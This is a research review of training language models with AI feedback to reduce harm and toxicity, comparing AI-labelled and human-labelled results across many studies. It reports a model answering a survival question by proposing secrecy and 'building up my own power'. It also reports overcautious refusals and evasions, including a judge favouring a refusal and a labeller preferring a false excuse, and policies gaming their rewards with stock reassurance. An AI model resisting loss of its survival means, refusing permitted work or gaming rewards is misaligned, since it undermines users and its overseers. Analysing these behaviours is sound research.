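A second measurement, which scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 4, supports this too. Bai and colleagues picked 64 provocative prompts by hand, generated 256 answers to each, and had a language model predict the scores. They had trained that model on earlier conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make an assistant say something harmful and rated their own success. On this scale, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the human-feedback model and both Constitutional AI models became steadily less harmful.

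In the crowdworkers' comparisons, the human-feedback model's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of training, even though the 0-to-4 measure showed it becoming safer. Bai and colleagues suspected that the model was becoming more evasive, which the crowdworkers penalised. If so, some of the Constitutional AI model's 120-point lead comes from giving better explanations, though how much is unknown.

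The 0-to-4 scores cannot replace the human comparison. No person rated these answers, and the workers whose ratings trained the scoring model may each have used the scale differently. Generating 256 answers per prompt gives a precise average for those 64 prompts but doesn't show how the models would score on others.

The human labellers also had weaker answers to compare. The AI labeller in Constitutional AI compared answers from a model already trained on rewritten answers, so good refusals were presumably common. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues examined Anthropic's published human labels and checked by hand about 4,200 answers that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful.

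| What the preferred answer was like | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons or explained the harm | 11.8% |
| Harmless only because the model failed to give a proper answer | 44.5% |
| Still harmful, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

The middle group included strings of punctuation, repetitions of the question and replies from models that had not understood it. A policy trained on such pairs can learn little about thoughtful refusals, however carefully people choose between the answers.

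AI feedback made it easier for Anthropic to change what it trained the model to do. When Anthropic decided that it disliked evasive answers, it could revise a few sentences of the instructions and generate new labels, while new human labels would have taken time and money. This is a good argument that the method is convenient and that the whole procedure is a good way to build a better assistant, but it doesn't show whether a model judges harm better than people given the same instructions and answers. To test that, Anthropic would have had to collect new human labels under the new instructions, and it did not.

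### Stock reassurance

Training for too long made the Constitutional AI models worse in ways that a harmlessness rating might miss. Some became too harsh with people who asked offensive questions, and others added the same comforting phrases to most of their answers. One model, when asked whether white people are superior to other races, correctly replied that the idea is false and harmful, but then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offered to listen.

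In a similar sample, a user asked whether one can trust Asians. The model objected to the stereotype and urged the user to learn about racism to become "an equal opportunity employer", although the user hadn't mentioned employing anyone, and then suggested therapy.

This is over-optimisation, as described earlier. The reward model had presumably learned that warm or disapproving language goes with less harmful answers, so the policy could get more reward by adding more of it. Some of the principles may have encouraged this. Under one, the labeller had to choose the answer that sounded most like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say, and the rewriting stage had already used the principle about a friend or therapist.

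Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the labeller's principles to discourage answers that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They also found that picking a principle at random for each label worked better than using the same one throughout. Their evidence was mostly impressions from reading the models' output, and they didn't report how often stock phrases appeared before or after the changes.

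Human labels can cause the same problem. In their earlier project, Bai and colleagues produced models that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that harmlessness had been too easy to learn. Their policy was already scoring near the top of the range on provocative prompts but still had much to learn about being helpful, so further training mostly exaggerated its caution. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved this. The reassuring phrases are therefore weak evidence against AI labels in particular, but they do mean a model's quality depends on when the developer stops training it.

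### Google's harmless rates

Lee and colleagues avoided several of these problems by training the same small model twice, using the same pairs of answers from Anthropic's crowdworker data on harm. For one version, the reward model learned from the crowdworkers' choices, and for the other, it learned from choices by PaLM 2 Large. Both versions started from PaLM 2 Extra Small, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. They used no rewriting stage, and human raters judged each finished answer separately as harmless or harmful.

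| Policy | Judged harmless | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Trained on human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Trained on AI labels | 88% | 91% |

The baseline's answers were harmful 36% of the time. Training with human labels cut that share by a third, to 24%, and training with AI labels cut it by two thirds, to 12%.

Three raters judged each of about 6,000 answers to some 2,000 prompts, which makes about 18,000 ratings. These totals also cover the summaries and helpfulness conversations in the same study, and Lee and colleagues do not say how many belonged to the harm test. The number of harm prompts cannot have been very large, because the test set for harm was a third of roughly 2,000 conversations. Still, the difference between the two trained policies was statistically significant. Even with only 200 prompts, a gap of 12 points would be about three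 times as large as a typical chance difference.

The instructions that put human labels at a disadvantage at Anthropic do not explain this gap. Google's raters only had to say whether an answer was harmful, so they did not penalise evasive replies. If anything, crowdworker labels that favour evasion should have helped here, but the policy trained on them still did worse.

The poor quality of the answers in Anthropic's data can't explain the gap on its own either, because both policies learned from the same pairs. Only the labels differed, in form as well as origin. The crowdworkers' labels were hard choices, while PaLM 2's were probabilities. If both answers in a pair are harmful and one is very slightly worse, the crowdworker's hard label still pushes their scores apart, while a soft label of 0.55 from PaLM 2 trains the reward model to score them nearly equally.

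Soft labels record uncertainty, which could matter a lot in data where so many pairs contain no good answer. Anthropic had found that soft AI labels worked much better than hard ones, but Lee and colleagues did not test a harmlessness policy trained on hard AI labels. Some of the 12-point difference may therefore come from recording uncertainty. Developers could also do this with human labels by asking several people about each pair and using the share who prefer each answer. The use of soft labels would also help explain why the reward model trained on AI labels produced the less harmful policy, even though it agreed with crowdworkers slightly less often than the one trained on human labels.

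The labeller was also much larger than the policy, so the policy could have become less harmful by learning from a more capable model. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can make *itself* less harmful, though this doesn't matter if the question is whether a developer with access to a strong model can do without crowdworkers. Lee and colleagues tested labellers of the same size as the policy on summaries and helpfulness, but not on harm. On summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labeller was larger, a difference that could be due to chance. On helpfulness, the labeller was the model that the policy started from, and it scored the policy's answers directly during training. People preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time. At Anthropic, a labeller with 52 billion parameters did help train a policy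 of the same size to be less harmful, although the training also used human labels for helpfulness.

### Harmless, but was it helpful?

Lee and colleagues at Google trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they reported only harmless rates for the harmlessness policy. The most important missing result is how helpful that policy was, because a model that answered every prompt with "I don't know" would presumably have a harmless rate close to 100%.

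The labeller's instructions did little to prevent this. In one of the two worked examples in its prompt, a user asks how to embezzle money. One reply explains how, and the other says, "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?" The example correctly marks the explanation as more harmful, but the policy then learns to prefer a reply that neither refuses nor makes much sense.

A later Anthropic study, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), compared models trained with and without human helpfulness labels. The researchers trained three versions of a 175-billion-parameter model from the same starting point for the same number of steps. The first learned only from 97,706 AI labels based on principles about what is good for humanity. The second also learned from an equal number of human helpfulness labels. The third used principles from the original Constitutional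 AI experiment, again with human helpfulness labels.

The researchers asked each version what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. The version trained without helpfulness labels replied that it was not designed to advise on complex ethical questions and recommended consulting human experts. The version with helpfulness labels added answered the question, saying that it would not deceive or harm anyone to ensure its survival. The third version suggested keeping the essential thing secret and "building up my own power". Each reply was the middle one of 17 answers ranked by a reward model, and the question was chosen because an earlier model had handled it badly. Training against ordinary harms had evidently not covered everything a developer might want a model to avoid.

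The first reply is harmless by almost any standard, and Google's raters would have counted it as a success. Slight evidence suggests that curt refusals don't explain the 88%. Lee and colleagues estimated what the rates would have been if all the policies had written answers of the baseline's average length, and the AI-label policy's rate rose to 91%. If the policy had gained its lead by giving short, safe replies, the adjustment should have lowered its rate. But this check can't distinguish a long, polite deflection from a useful answer.

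## Do the gains recur in other models and with other kinds of AI feedback?

Anthropic and Google ran those experiments on private models that outsiders could not retrain. Other researchers have since tried AI feedback on small, openly available models. Developers have also changed the feedback, replacing the broad question of which answer is less harmful with long lists of yes-or-no checks or a classifier that flags unsafe text. Harm usually fell in these later experiments. When OpenAI compared its method with human labels, the human labels produced the safer model, but that model refused many more harmless requests.

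### Constitutional AI on a small open model

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest. Zhang first used a public set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 rewrites of its own answers to provocative questions from Anthropic's crowdworker data. In the second stage, Zhang used DPO to train the model on 5,000 preference labels from GPT-4o.

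| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |
| MT-Bench, first question | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in the HEx-PHI collection that got a harmful answer, fell by 29 percentage points, a relative drop of about 41%. Zhang doesn't name the judge that decided which answers were harmful, so it is hard to know how strict the test was. The score on MT-Bench, which rates ordinary two-turn conversations out of 10, also fell. Most of that loss came on the follow-up question, where the score dropped by one point, perhaps because each training example paired a single question with a single answer.

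Zhang's experiment can't support the conclusion that only larger models can improve themselves. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, made all the preference labels, so the second stage was not self-improvement. Zhang also tested only the starting model and the finished one, so there is no way to tell how much of the 29 points came from Llama's own rewrites and how much from GPT-4o's choices. The only larger model to compare with was Anthropic's from 2022.

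The "collapse" in the title of Zhang's paper refers to some of the trained model's answers ending in a loop of polite goodbyes, each wishing the user a great day and adding a smiley. This is milder than what researchers normally call collapse, in which a model degrades because it trains on text that models wrote. Zhang traced the loops to the rewrites used for training, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate. A simple filter on the training data might have prevented the problem, and Zhang recommends cleaning the rewrites before using them.

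In one example of GPT-4o's labelling from Zhang, a user asks which bank robbers in history were the most effective. One answer declines on the grounds that a reply "would require an immense amount of research", and the other warns that robbery is a serious crime and that nobody should celebrate its successes. GPT-4o chose the first. That answer is harmless, but its excuse is false, and Anthropic designed its method partly to eliminate such evasions.

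### Criticism without training

Zhang's first stage relies on a small model's ability to criticise its own answers usefully. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested this ability in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after removing the models' tendency to refuse requests. Each model answered 90 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, then criticised its answer and rewrote it. The researchers did not train the models on the results, so they measured the quality of the rewrites that Constitutional AI would train on, not the effect of that training.

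The two models built on Llama improved most. One of them, which had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, produced no harmful rewrites in several of the six categories of harm. But each category had only 15 requests. With so few, a model whose rewrites were harmful 18% of the time would still produce no harmful ones about one time in 20.

Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved much less, mainly because their critiques missed the harm. Some critiques even included suggestions for improving the harmful answer. The ordinary Llama 3.1 often identified the harm, but then added a warning and kept the dangerous content. Fine-tuning on rewrites like these could teach a model to put disclaimers on harmful instructions.

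The models may have been able to recognize more harm than they identified in their criticism. When asked whether a described action was wrong, the version of Qwen2.5 in this test almost always answered "no", but it could pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Lin and colleagues had also found that how accurately a labeller judged harm depended heavily on the prompt.

It also isn't clear that the criticism caused the improvement, because Chacón Menke and Phan did not test a version without it. The rewriting instruction told the model to refuse politely if the question was harmful, and all the test questions were harmful. A model could have followed that instruction without any criticism, as Anthropic's larger models did when they rewrote answers directly.

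### Scoring answers against many small rules

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the labeller to decide what harm is. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI wanted much tighter control over that decision. The company had detailed policies on what its models should refuse and in what tone.

They first decided how the model should answer each type of request. A request for criminal advice should get a brief apology and a plain refusal. Someone who asks for methods of suicide should get a sympathetic reply that acknowledges their distress but withholds the methods. If a user wants help classifying hateful text, or a summary of a historical crime, the model should simply help.

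The team then broke these policies into short true-or-false statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology, refuses, or criticises the user's morals. A language model called the grader reads an answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true. This is easier than judging an answer against a whole policy at once. Each type of request has about 20 of these probabilities, including a few for overall grades, such as "ideal", that combine several statements.

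During reinforcement learning, the grader checks every fresh answer, and its results are added to the score from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is a probability from the grader, and each w is the weight given to that statement. The weight should be negative for a statement like "contains disallowed content".

To find the weights, the team had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model ought to refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one answer that complied. The policy already determines how the four should rank, so nobody has to compare them by hand. For each pair, the fitting procedure tries to reduce this loss:

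loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2 points to instructions for a bomb and 0.5 to a polite refusal. With no rules, the loss is 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the weights add 2 points for a refusal and subtract 1 for disallowed content, the instructions total 1 and the refusal totals 2.5, so the loss is zero. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

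The method still needed human labels for 518 answers, which researchers used to improve the wording of the grader's prompts. The largest grader, a model about the size of GPT-4, was right about 94% of the time on these answers, compared with 75% for the next size down and 44% for the smallest. Weak graders made the trained policy refuse more, but not much less safe.

### Rules against human labels

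For comparison, the team trained another policy on human safety labels. For each safety-related request, experienced annotators wrote prompts to get four varied answers, rated the answers from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, and supplied an ideal answer. The team used the ratings to train a reward model. They trained a third policy for helpfulness, without safety data.

| Policy | Safe according to people | Safe according to Llama Guard 2 | Safe according to OpenAI's grader |
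|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 85.7% | 69.3% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Rules and AI grader | 97.3% | 95.2% | 96.0% |

*Share of answers without disallowed content, from Mu and colleagues. The people judged answers to 353 prompts, and the two models judged answers to 790 unsafe ones.*

The rules clearly reduced harm. The share of unsafe prompts that got unsafe answers fell from about 14% to 5% when measured with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. It fell from 31% to 4% when measured with OpenAI's own grader, but that figure is less trustworthy because the grader had also supplied the reward. With human labels, the share was even lower, about 1% or less on both measures.

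The human judges were researchers on the team who did not know which policy had written which answer. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal, and the reported error margins imply that the judges' percentages cover all 353, so they make all three policies look safer than they were on harmful requests. If all the unsafe answers came from those 70 prompts, the helpfulness-only policy failed on about 32% of them and the policy trained with the rules failed on about 14%.

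OpenAI nevertheless presented its method as the better one. Its main result was a combined score that also counts needless refusals, on which the policy trained with rules got 97.1 and the one trained with human labels got 91.7. The policy trained without safety data also beat the human-label policy, with 95.8. A developer who cares mostly about preventing harm could conclude from the same experiment that human labels work better.

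The human labels might also have done better with a different set of answers. The first policy trained on them refused every harmless request in the test. Mu and colleagues found that annotators had included a badly rated refusal for only a third of the harmless prompts, so the reward model was trained on too few examples of unnecessary refusals. The team added such examples by hand and retrained, and the table shows the results of this second attempt. In another experiment, some annotators had favoured answers that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. Better instructions could have prevented both problems.

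The two policies also differed in how the feedback was used. The human ratings trained a reward model, which then scored the policy's answers, while the AI grader scored each new answer directly. Either method could have used the other's arrangement. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of who did the labelling less well than the one by Lee and colleagues, who changed only the labels.

Mu and colleagues separated the effect of the grader from that of the example answers by training one version on the ideal answers but leaving the rules out of the reinforcement learning. This version was moderately safer than the helpfulness-only policy, and the full method was safer still, so the AI grades accounted for part of the gain. The team also cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the number it had labelled for the rules. In a smaller model, training with this reduced data gave a combined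 score of 81.5, against 94.1 with the rules. The comparison is rough because annotators labelled the safety data while researchers labelled the answers for the rules, but it suggests that a small amount of human labelling is more effective when used for the rules.

### A safety classifier as the reward

Many companies already run a safety classifier alongside their chatbots to block harmful requests and answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how such a classifier can also supply the reward in training. Qwen3Guard is a language model trained to label text as safe, unsafe or, where reasonable policies differ, controversial. It learned from 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others by a vote among several Qwen models, guided by a small set of human labels. Much of the judgment behind the reward therefore comes from earlier models.

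The team used the 4-billion-parameter version of the classifier to train Qwen3-4B, a chatbot of the same size. The chatbot answered each of a large set of harmful prompts eight times. The team then discarded every prompt whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the training compares answers to the same prompt, and the chatbot learns little when they all get the same reward.

In the simplest version, an answer earned 1 point if the classifier marked both the final text and any reasoning before it as safe, and 0 otherwise. The policy became almost perfectly safe, but mostly by refusing. The team therefore tried a second reward based on a separate model's score for helpfulness, with these limits:

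- An unsafe answer gets −10, or its helpfulness score if that is even lower.
- A refusal gets −5, or its helpfulness score if that is even lower.
- Any other answer gets its helpfulness score.

Suppose three answers would each score 3 for helpfulness, but one is unsafe and another is a refusal. The unsafe answer earns −10, the refusal earns −5, and the answer that is neither earns 3. All the training prompts were harmful, so the policy lost points even for justified refusals. It scored highest when it engaged with the request without providing anything dangerous.

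| Reward | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-4B) | 47.5% | 64.7% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100% |
| Safety and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% |

*Results without step-by-step reasoning, from the Qwen team.*

The improvement was about as large when the chatbot reasoned before answering. Under the second reward, safety rose from 43.8% to 83.4% on one measure and from 59.0% to 97.4% on the other. Reasoning got a little worse in other areas. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

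The Qwen team sensibly did not use Qwen3Guard to judge a policy trained with its feedback. They instead used a larger Qwen model and WildGuard, a classifier from outside the company. Both measured a large improvement in safety, but their estimates of the remaining harm differed. The larger Qwen model might have been expected to favor another Qwen model, but it found unsafe content in 13.5% of the final policy's answers, seven times as many as WildGuard did.

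The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of attack. The experiment shows that a classifier can supply a useful reward, but it doesn't show whether people would have supplied a better one, because the team didn't train a policy on human labels. Still, both trained versions started from the same model and the team published results from before and after, so the change in safety can be traced to this round of training, which is rarely possible with a commercial chatbot.

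### Results from 2026

Newer studies often compare complete training methods in which AI feedback is one component. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), GPT-4o graded answers during the training of a reasoning model, and LlamaGuard judged the results. The researchers compared samples of both models' decisions with human ones. The trained model resisted an average of 97.33% of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Three models trained with rival methods resisted between 86.67% and 93.67%. All four refused every harmful request without a jailbreak, so the older, easier test no longer showed any difference between them. The jailbreak results show that the method as a whole works well, but they don't show how much GPT-4o's grades contributed.

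AI feedback is also used beyond chat, for agents that carry out tasks with tools. Bad judgments can be harder to spot there because the labeller has to assess a whole series of actions. In an example from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), an agent made four attempts at a harmless request, and a judge compared every pair of attempts, giving 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie.

| Attempt | Points |
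|---|---|
| Used the files it had been given | 2.5 |
| Refused the request | 2.0 |
| Answered without using the files | 1.0 |
| Gave generic content without using the files | 0.5 |

The judge ranked the refusal second, although its instructions were to favour helpful answers in borderline cases. It was also inconsistent, preferring the best attempt to the refusal and the refusal to the third attempt, but calling the best and third attempts a tie. Adding up the points still produces a usable ranking, with the right attempt first. The researchers chose this single example to show that some excess caution remained, so it doesn't indicate how often such rankings occur.

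None of this work repeats the matched comparison by Lee and colleagues on a current model. In their April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still use that study and Constitutional AI to explain how AI feedback works. They also describe new theoretical work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, and on when that is enough to recover people's actual preferences. This work may be closer to what developers now need, since few of them rely on only one kind of label.

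### What the companies say about their own models

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its Constitutional AI model had received "no human data on harmlessness". It made no such claim when it introduced Claude's new constitution in January 2026. The new constitution replaced a list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic hoped this would help Claude handle situations that no rule covers. Claude uses the document to produce part of its training data, which now includes example conversations and answers as well as rankings of responses.

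People still provide feedback on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of the company's crowdworkers. According to The Next Web's article on an Anthropic risk report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They produced about 133 million exchanges with its models. These figures cover every kind of feedback, and it is unknown how many of the exchanges became labels for harm.

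Many things affect a released model's safety record, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did better on the company's website, where each conversation starts with safety instructions. Fable 5.1 also has extra filters that block some dangerous requests. If Fable 5.1 rarely causes harm in practice, the filters or the instructions may be much of the reason. Likewise, the slightly worse results for Mythos 5.1 are not evidence that AI feedback has stopped working. To measure the contribution of AI feedback, Anthropic would have to train a second version of the model without the AI rankings and run the same tests on both.

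*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites documents in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind also endorse defence in depth, the principle that a system should have several layers of protection in case one fails. How well this works depends on whether the layers fail in the same cases. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases.

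Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many safety techniques share weaknesses. AI feedback could add to these shared weaknesses if a developer uses the same model for more than one layer of protection. The Qwen team, for instance, offers Qwen3Guard both as a reward for training and as a filter for finished chatbots. If the classifier wrongly passes some kind of harmful answer, the model being trained can be rewarded for producing it, and the filter will then let it through to the user.

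## Does AI feedback lower toxicity, and can the scores be trusted?

Most experiments so far have measured harm in general, which includes both dangerous help and abusive language. A few studies measured toxic language separately, and in each, training on automatic judgments reduced it. But these studies also nearly always used an automatic classifier to count the toxic answers, so their results are only as reliable as that classifier.

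*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, contains the most direct test of ordinary RLAIF. The team used ChatGPT to label answers for a 13-billion-parameter model. They measured toxicity with about 6,500 toxic prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and toxic machine-written statements about minority groups, and used a classifier made for that collection to judge the answers. The toxic statements are mostly hateful by implication. The team also tried a hybrid version of RLAIF with AI red-teaming, in which GPT-4 picked out prompts that the model still answered harmfully, and the model rewrote those answers to make extra training pairs.

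| | Toxic answers | Count out of 6,500 | Count out of 654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.84% | 120 | 12 |
| Ordinary RLAIF, step 360 | 0.76% | 49 | 5 |
| Hybrid RLAIF, step 360 | 0.61% | 40 | 4 |
| Ordinary RLAIF, lowest point | 0.61% | 40 | 4 |
| Hybrid RLAIF, lowest point | 0.31% | 20 | 2 |

*Percentages from Li and colleagues. The counts follow from them.*

At step 360, the two methods differ by about nine answers in 6,500, no more than a typical chance difference. The last two rows, where red-teaming looks better, show whichever saved version of each policy had the lowest toxicity on this same test, and that lowest score is partly luck when scores fluctuate during training.

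The final column is included because the published rates follow an odd pattern. They all correspond almost exactly to whole numbers of answers out of 654, about a tenth of the 6,500 prompts, and 0.61% appears a third time for a version trained without the red-teaming. Rates measured on 6,500 answers would rarely line up like this. If Li and colleagues scored all the prompts, toxic answers fell from 120 to 49, which could not be chance, but if they scored only a tenth, the fall was from 12 to 5, which could be.

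### One classifier as labeller and judge

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, replaced the chatbot labeller with a toxicity classifier, a small language model that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They trained a version of Google's Gemma-3-1B that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from news sites. For each comment, the reply with the lowest score became the preferred answer for DPO, and the reply with the highest score became the rejected one.

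On 100 new comments, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. For a share p measured on n answers, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives standard errors of 4.2 percentage points before training and 3.1 after. The standard error of the difference is √(4.2² + 3.1²), or about 5.2 points, so the 95% range for the 12-point improvement is roughly 2 to 22 points. Toxicity probably did fall, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, because Wehner and Fritz did only one run, as they point out.

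A larger test would narrow that range, but the same classifier chose the training pairs and scored the result, so the policy may only have learned to avoid words that this classifier rates as toxic.

Wehner and Fritz also labelled pairs with probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity whether its reply is toxic. The policies trained this way gave toxic replies 14% or 15% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 11%. This test is slightly more independent because the classifier didn't choose the pairs, but the probes were trained on its outputs.

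Training against a text classifier may also make the remaining toxicity harder to detect from inside the model, though a single run is thin evidence for this. When the researchers fitted new probes to the policy trained on the classifier's choices, the probes ranked a toxic reply above a harmless one 77% of the time. For the policy trained on a single probe's choices, the figure was 93%.

A better design uses one classifier to supply the reward and another to evaluate the results. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) does this with RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings from the web that a model has to continue. The second classifier scored 500 separate prompts at every training step. However, that classifier, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, was built to find hate speech in Danish, and the prompts are in English, so it may measure toxicity poorly even though it is independent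 of the reward classifier. The researchers took it from a published example, as others had before them.

### Larger drops on text continuation

Two studies from 2026 report much higher starting toxicity and larger falls. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with their own method. They trained on ready-made pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. The result therefore shows what DPO can do with good labels, but doesn't test whether an AI labeller can provide them.

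In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had models do all the labelling. Each model first listed words as signs of toxicity in its own writing. It then continued ToxiGen prompts, and whenever a listed word appeared, it checked the sentence and rewrote it if toxic. The original and the rewrite became a pair for DPO.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Average score, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.513 | 0.224 |
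| Gemma-2B | Average score, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.486 | 0.244 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Toxic answers, ToxiGen | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Toxic answers, ToxiGen | 38.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Toxic answers, ToxiGen | 33.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Toxic answers, ToxiGen | 37.1% | 13.7% |

*The first two rows are from Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, the others from Zhang and colleagues. Google's Perspective API judged both.*

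With 4,000 test prompts, chance would typically move the ToxiGen figures by less than one point, and the judge was separate from the labeller. But the training prompts also came from ToxiGen, so the policies may have improved less on other kinds of text.

Training on the models' own labels lowered toxicity more than training on human rewrites. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same four models on ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences that people had rewritten politely, between 16% and 34% of the answers were still toxic. This isn't a fair comparison of human and AI labels, because the ParaDetox sentences weren't written by the models being trained and didn't come from ToxiGen.

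Toxicity rates are only meaningful when compared with other rates from the same test. Li and colleagues measured a starting rate of 1.84% on ToxiGen, before reinforcement learning, while Zhang and colleagues measured starting rates of 34% to 40%, although both teams began with models trained as assistants. The two teams used different judges and different versions of the prompts. The task probably mattered too, because Zhang and colleagues had the models continue the text, and a list of hateful remarks naturally continues with another one. Even within their paper, the untrained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 33.7% in one comparison and 26.8% in another.

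### Why little toxicity is left to remove

Wehner and Fritz chose an untuned model on purpose, because the instruction-tuned version of Gemma "barely shows toxic responses" to their prompts. AI feedback has little to work with in such a model. Suppose that each reply is toxic with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a set of five contains at least one toxic reply is

1 − (1 − p)^5

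When 23% of outputs are toxic, nearly three quarters of the sets contain at least one toxic output, so most pairs can teach the policy to avoid toxicity. At 1%, only about one set in 20 does. In the other 19, the label depends on a score difference such as 0.002 versus 0.001, which reflects some trivial difference in wording.

Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a policy in training eventually writes bad answers so seldom that the algorithm rarely gets the chance to penalise one. A simplified case shows how much this slows learning. If the policy has only two possible answers, one of them toxic with probability p, the standard update lowers p at a rate proportional to

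p² × (1 − p)²

One factor of p × (1 − p) appears because the policy has to produce both answers to learn which is better. The other appears because a given adjustment changes a probability less when it is close to zero. As a result, lowering p from 1% to 0.5% takes about nine times as much training as lowering it from 10% to 5%.

This does not show up in the average reward. In a small experiment in the same paper, several training methods reached almost the same average reward, but one that targeted the worst answers left fewer of them. Red-teaming at Tencent served the same purpose. Li and colleagues noted that their model had already learned to refuse many harmful prompts, so those prompts taught it little. They started with 14,000 prompts and ended up with 1,000 that still drew harmful answers.

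This may be why researchers keep returning to old models. *RL-IF* (October 2026) used GPT-Neo, a base model from 2021, to test a faster way of training against a toxicity classifier. Such a model produces a lot of toxic text, so differences between methods are easy to see, but the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much a current assistant would improve. Zhang and colleagues' results do suggest that assistants can still write toxic text and do so when someone sets up the right context. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recognised toxic statements almost perfectly when asked, but wrote toxic continuations 39.5% of the time.

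### What a Perspective score means

For most of a decade, "toxicity" in this research has usually meant a high score from the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates text from 0 to 1. Researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

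RealToxicityPrompts depends on Perspective from start to finish. Its makers used the scores to choose 100,000 sentences from web pages, a quarter from each quarter of the scale, and cut each sentence into an opening and an ending. A model continues every opening, typically 25 times, and Perspective scores the results. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, describe three common ways to summarise them:

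- Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that score as toxic.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25.
- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over all prompts.

The percentage of continuations that are toxic and the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 can give very different impressions of the same model. If 2% of continuations are toxic and the toxic ones are spread evenly, that chance is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. One paper could therefore correctly report 2% and another 40%.

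The score can overstate the probability that a reader would find a model's output toxic, which is how people often interpret it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection of texts that was half toxic, a far higher share than in the output of most models. If the scores are perfectly accurate for such a collection, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. But if only one text in 20 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, so the same score gives odds of 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. A score of 0.5 gives a probability of just 5%. As a model produces less toxic text, false alarms therefore make up a larger share of the answers flagged as toxic.

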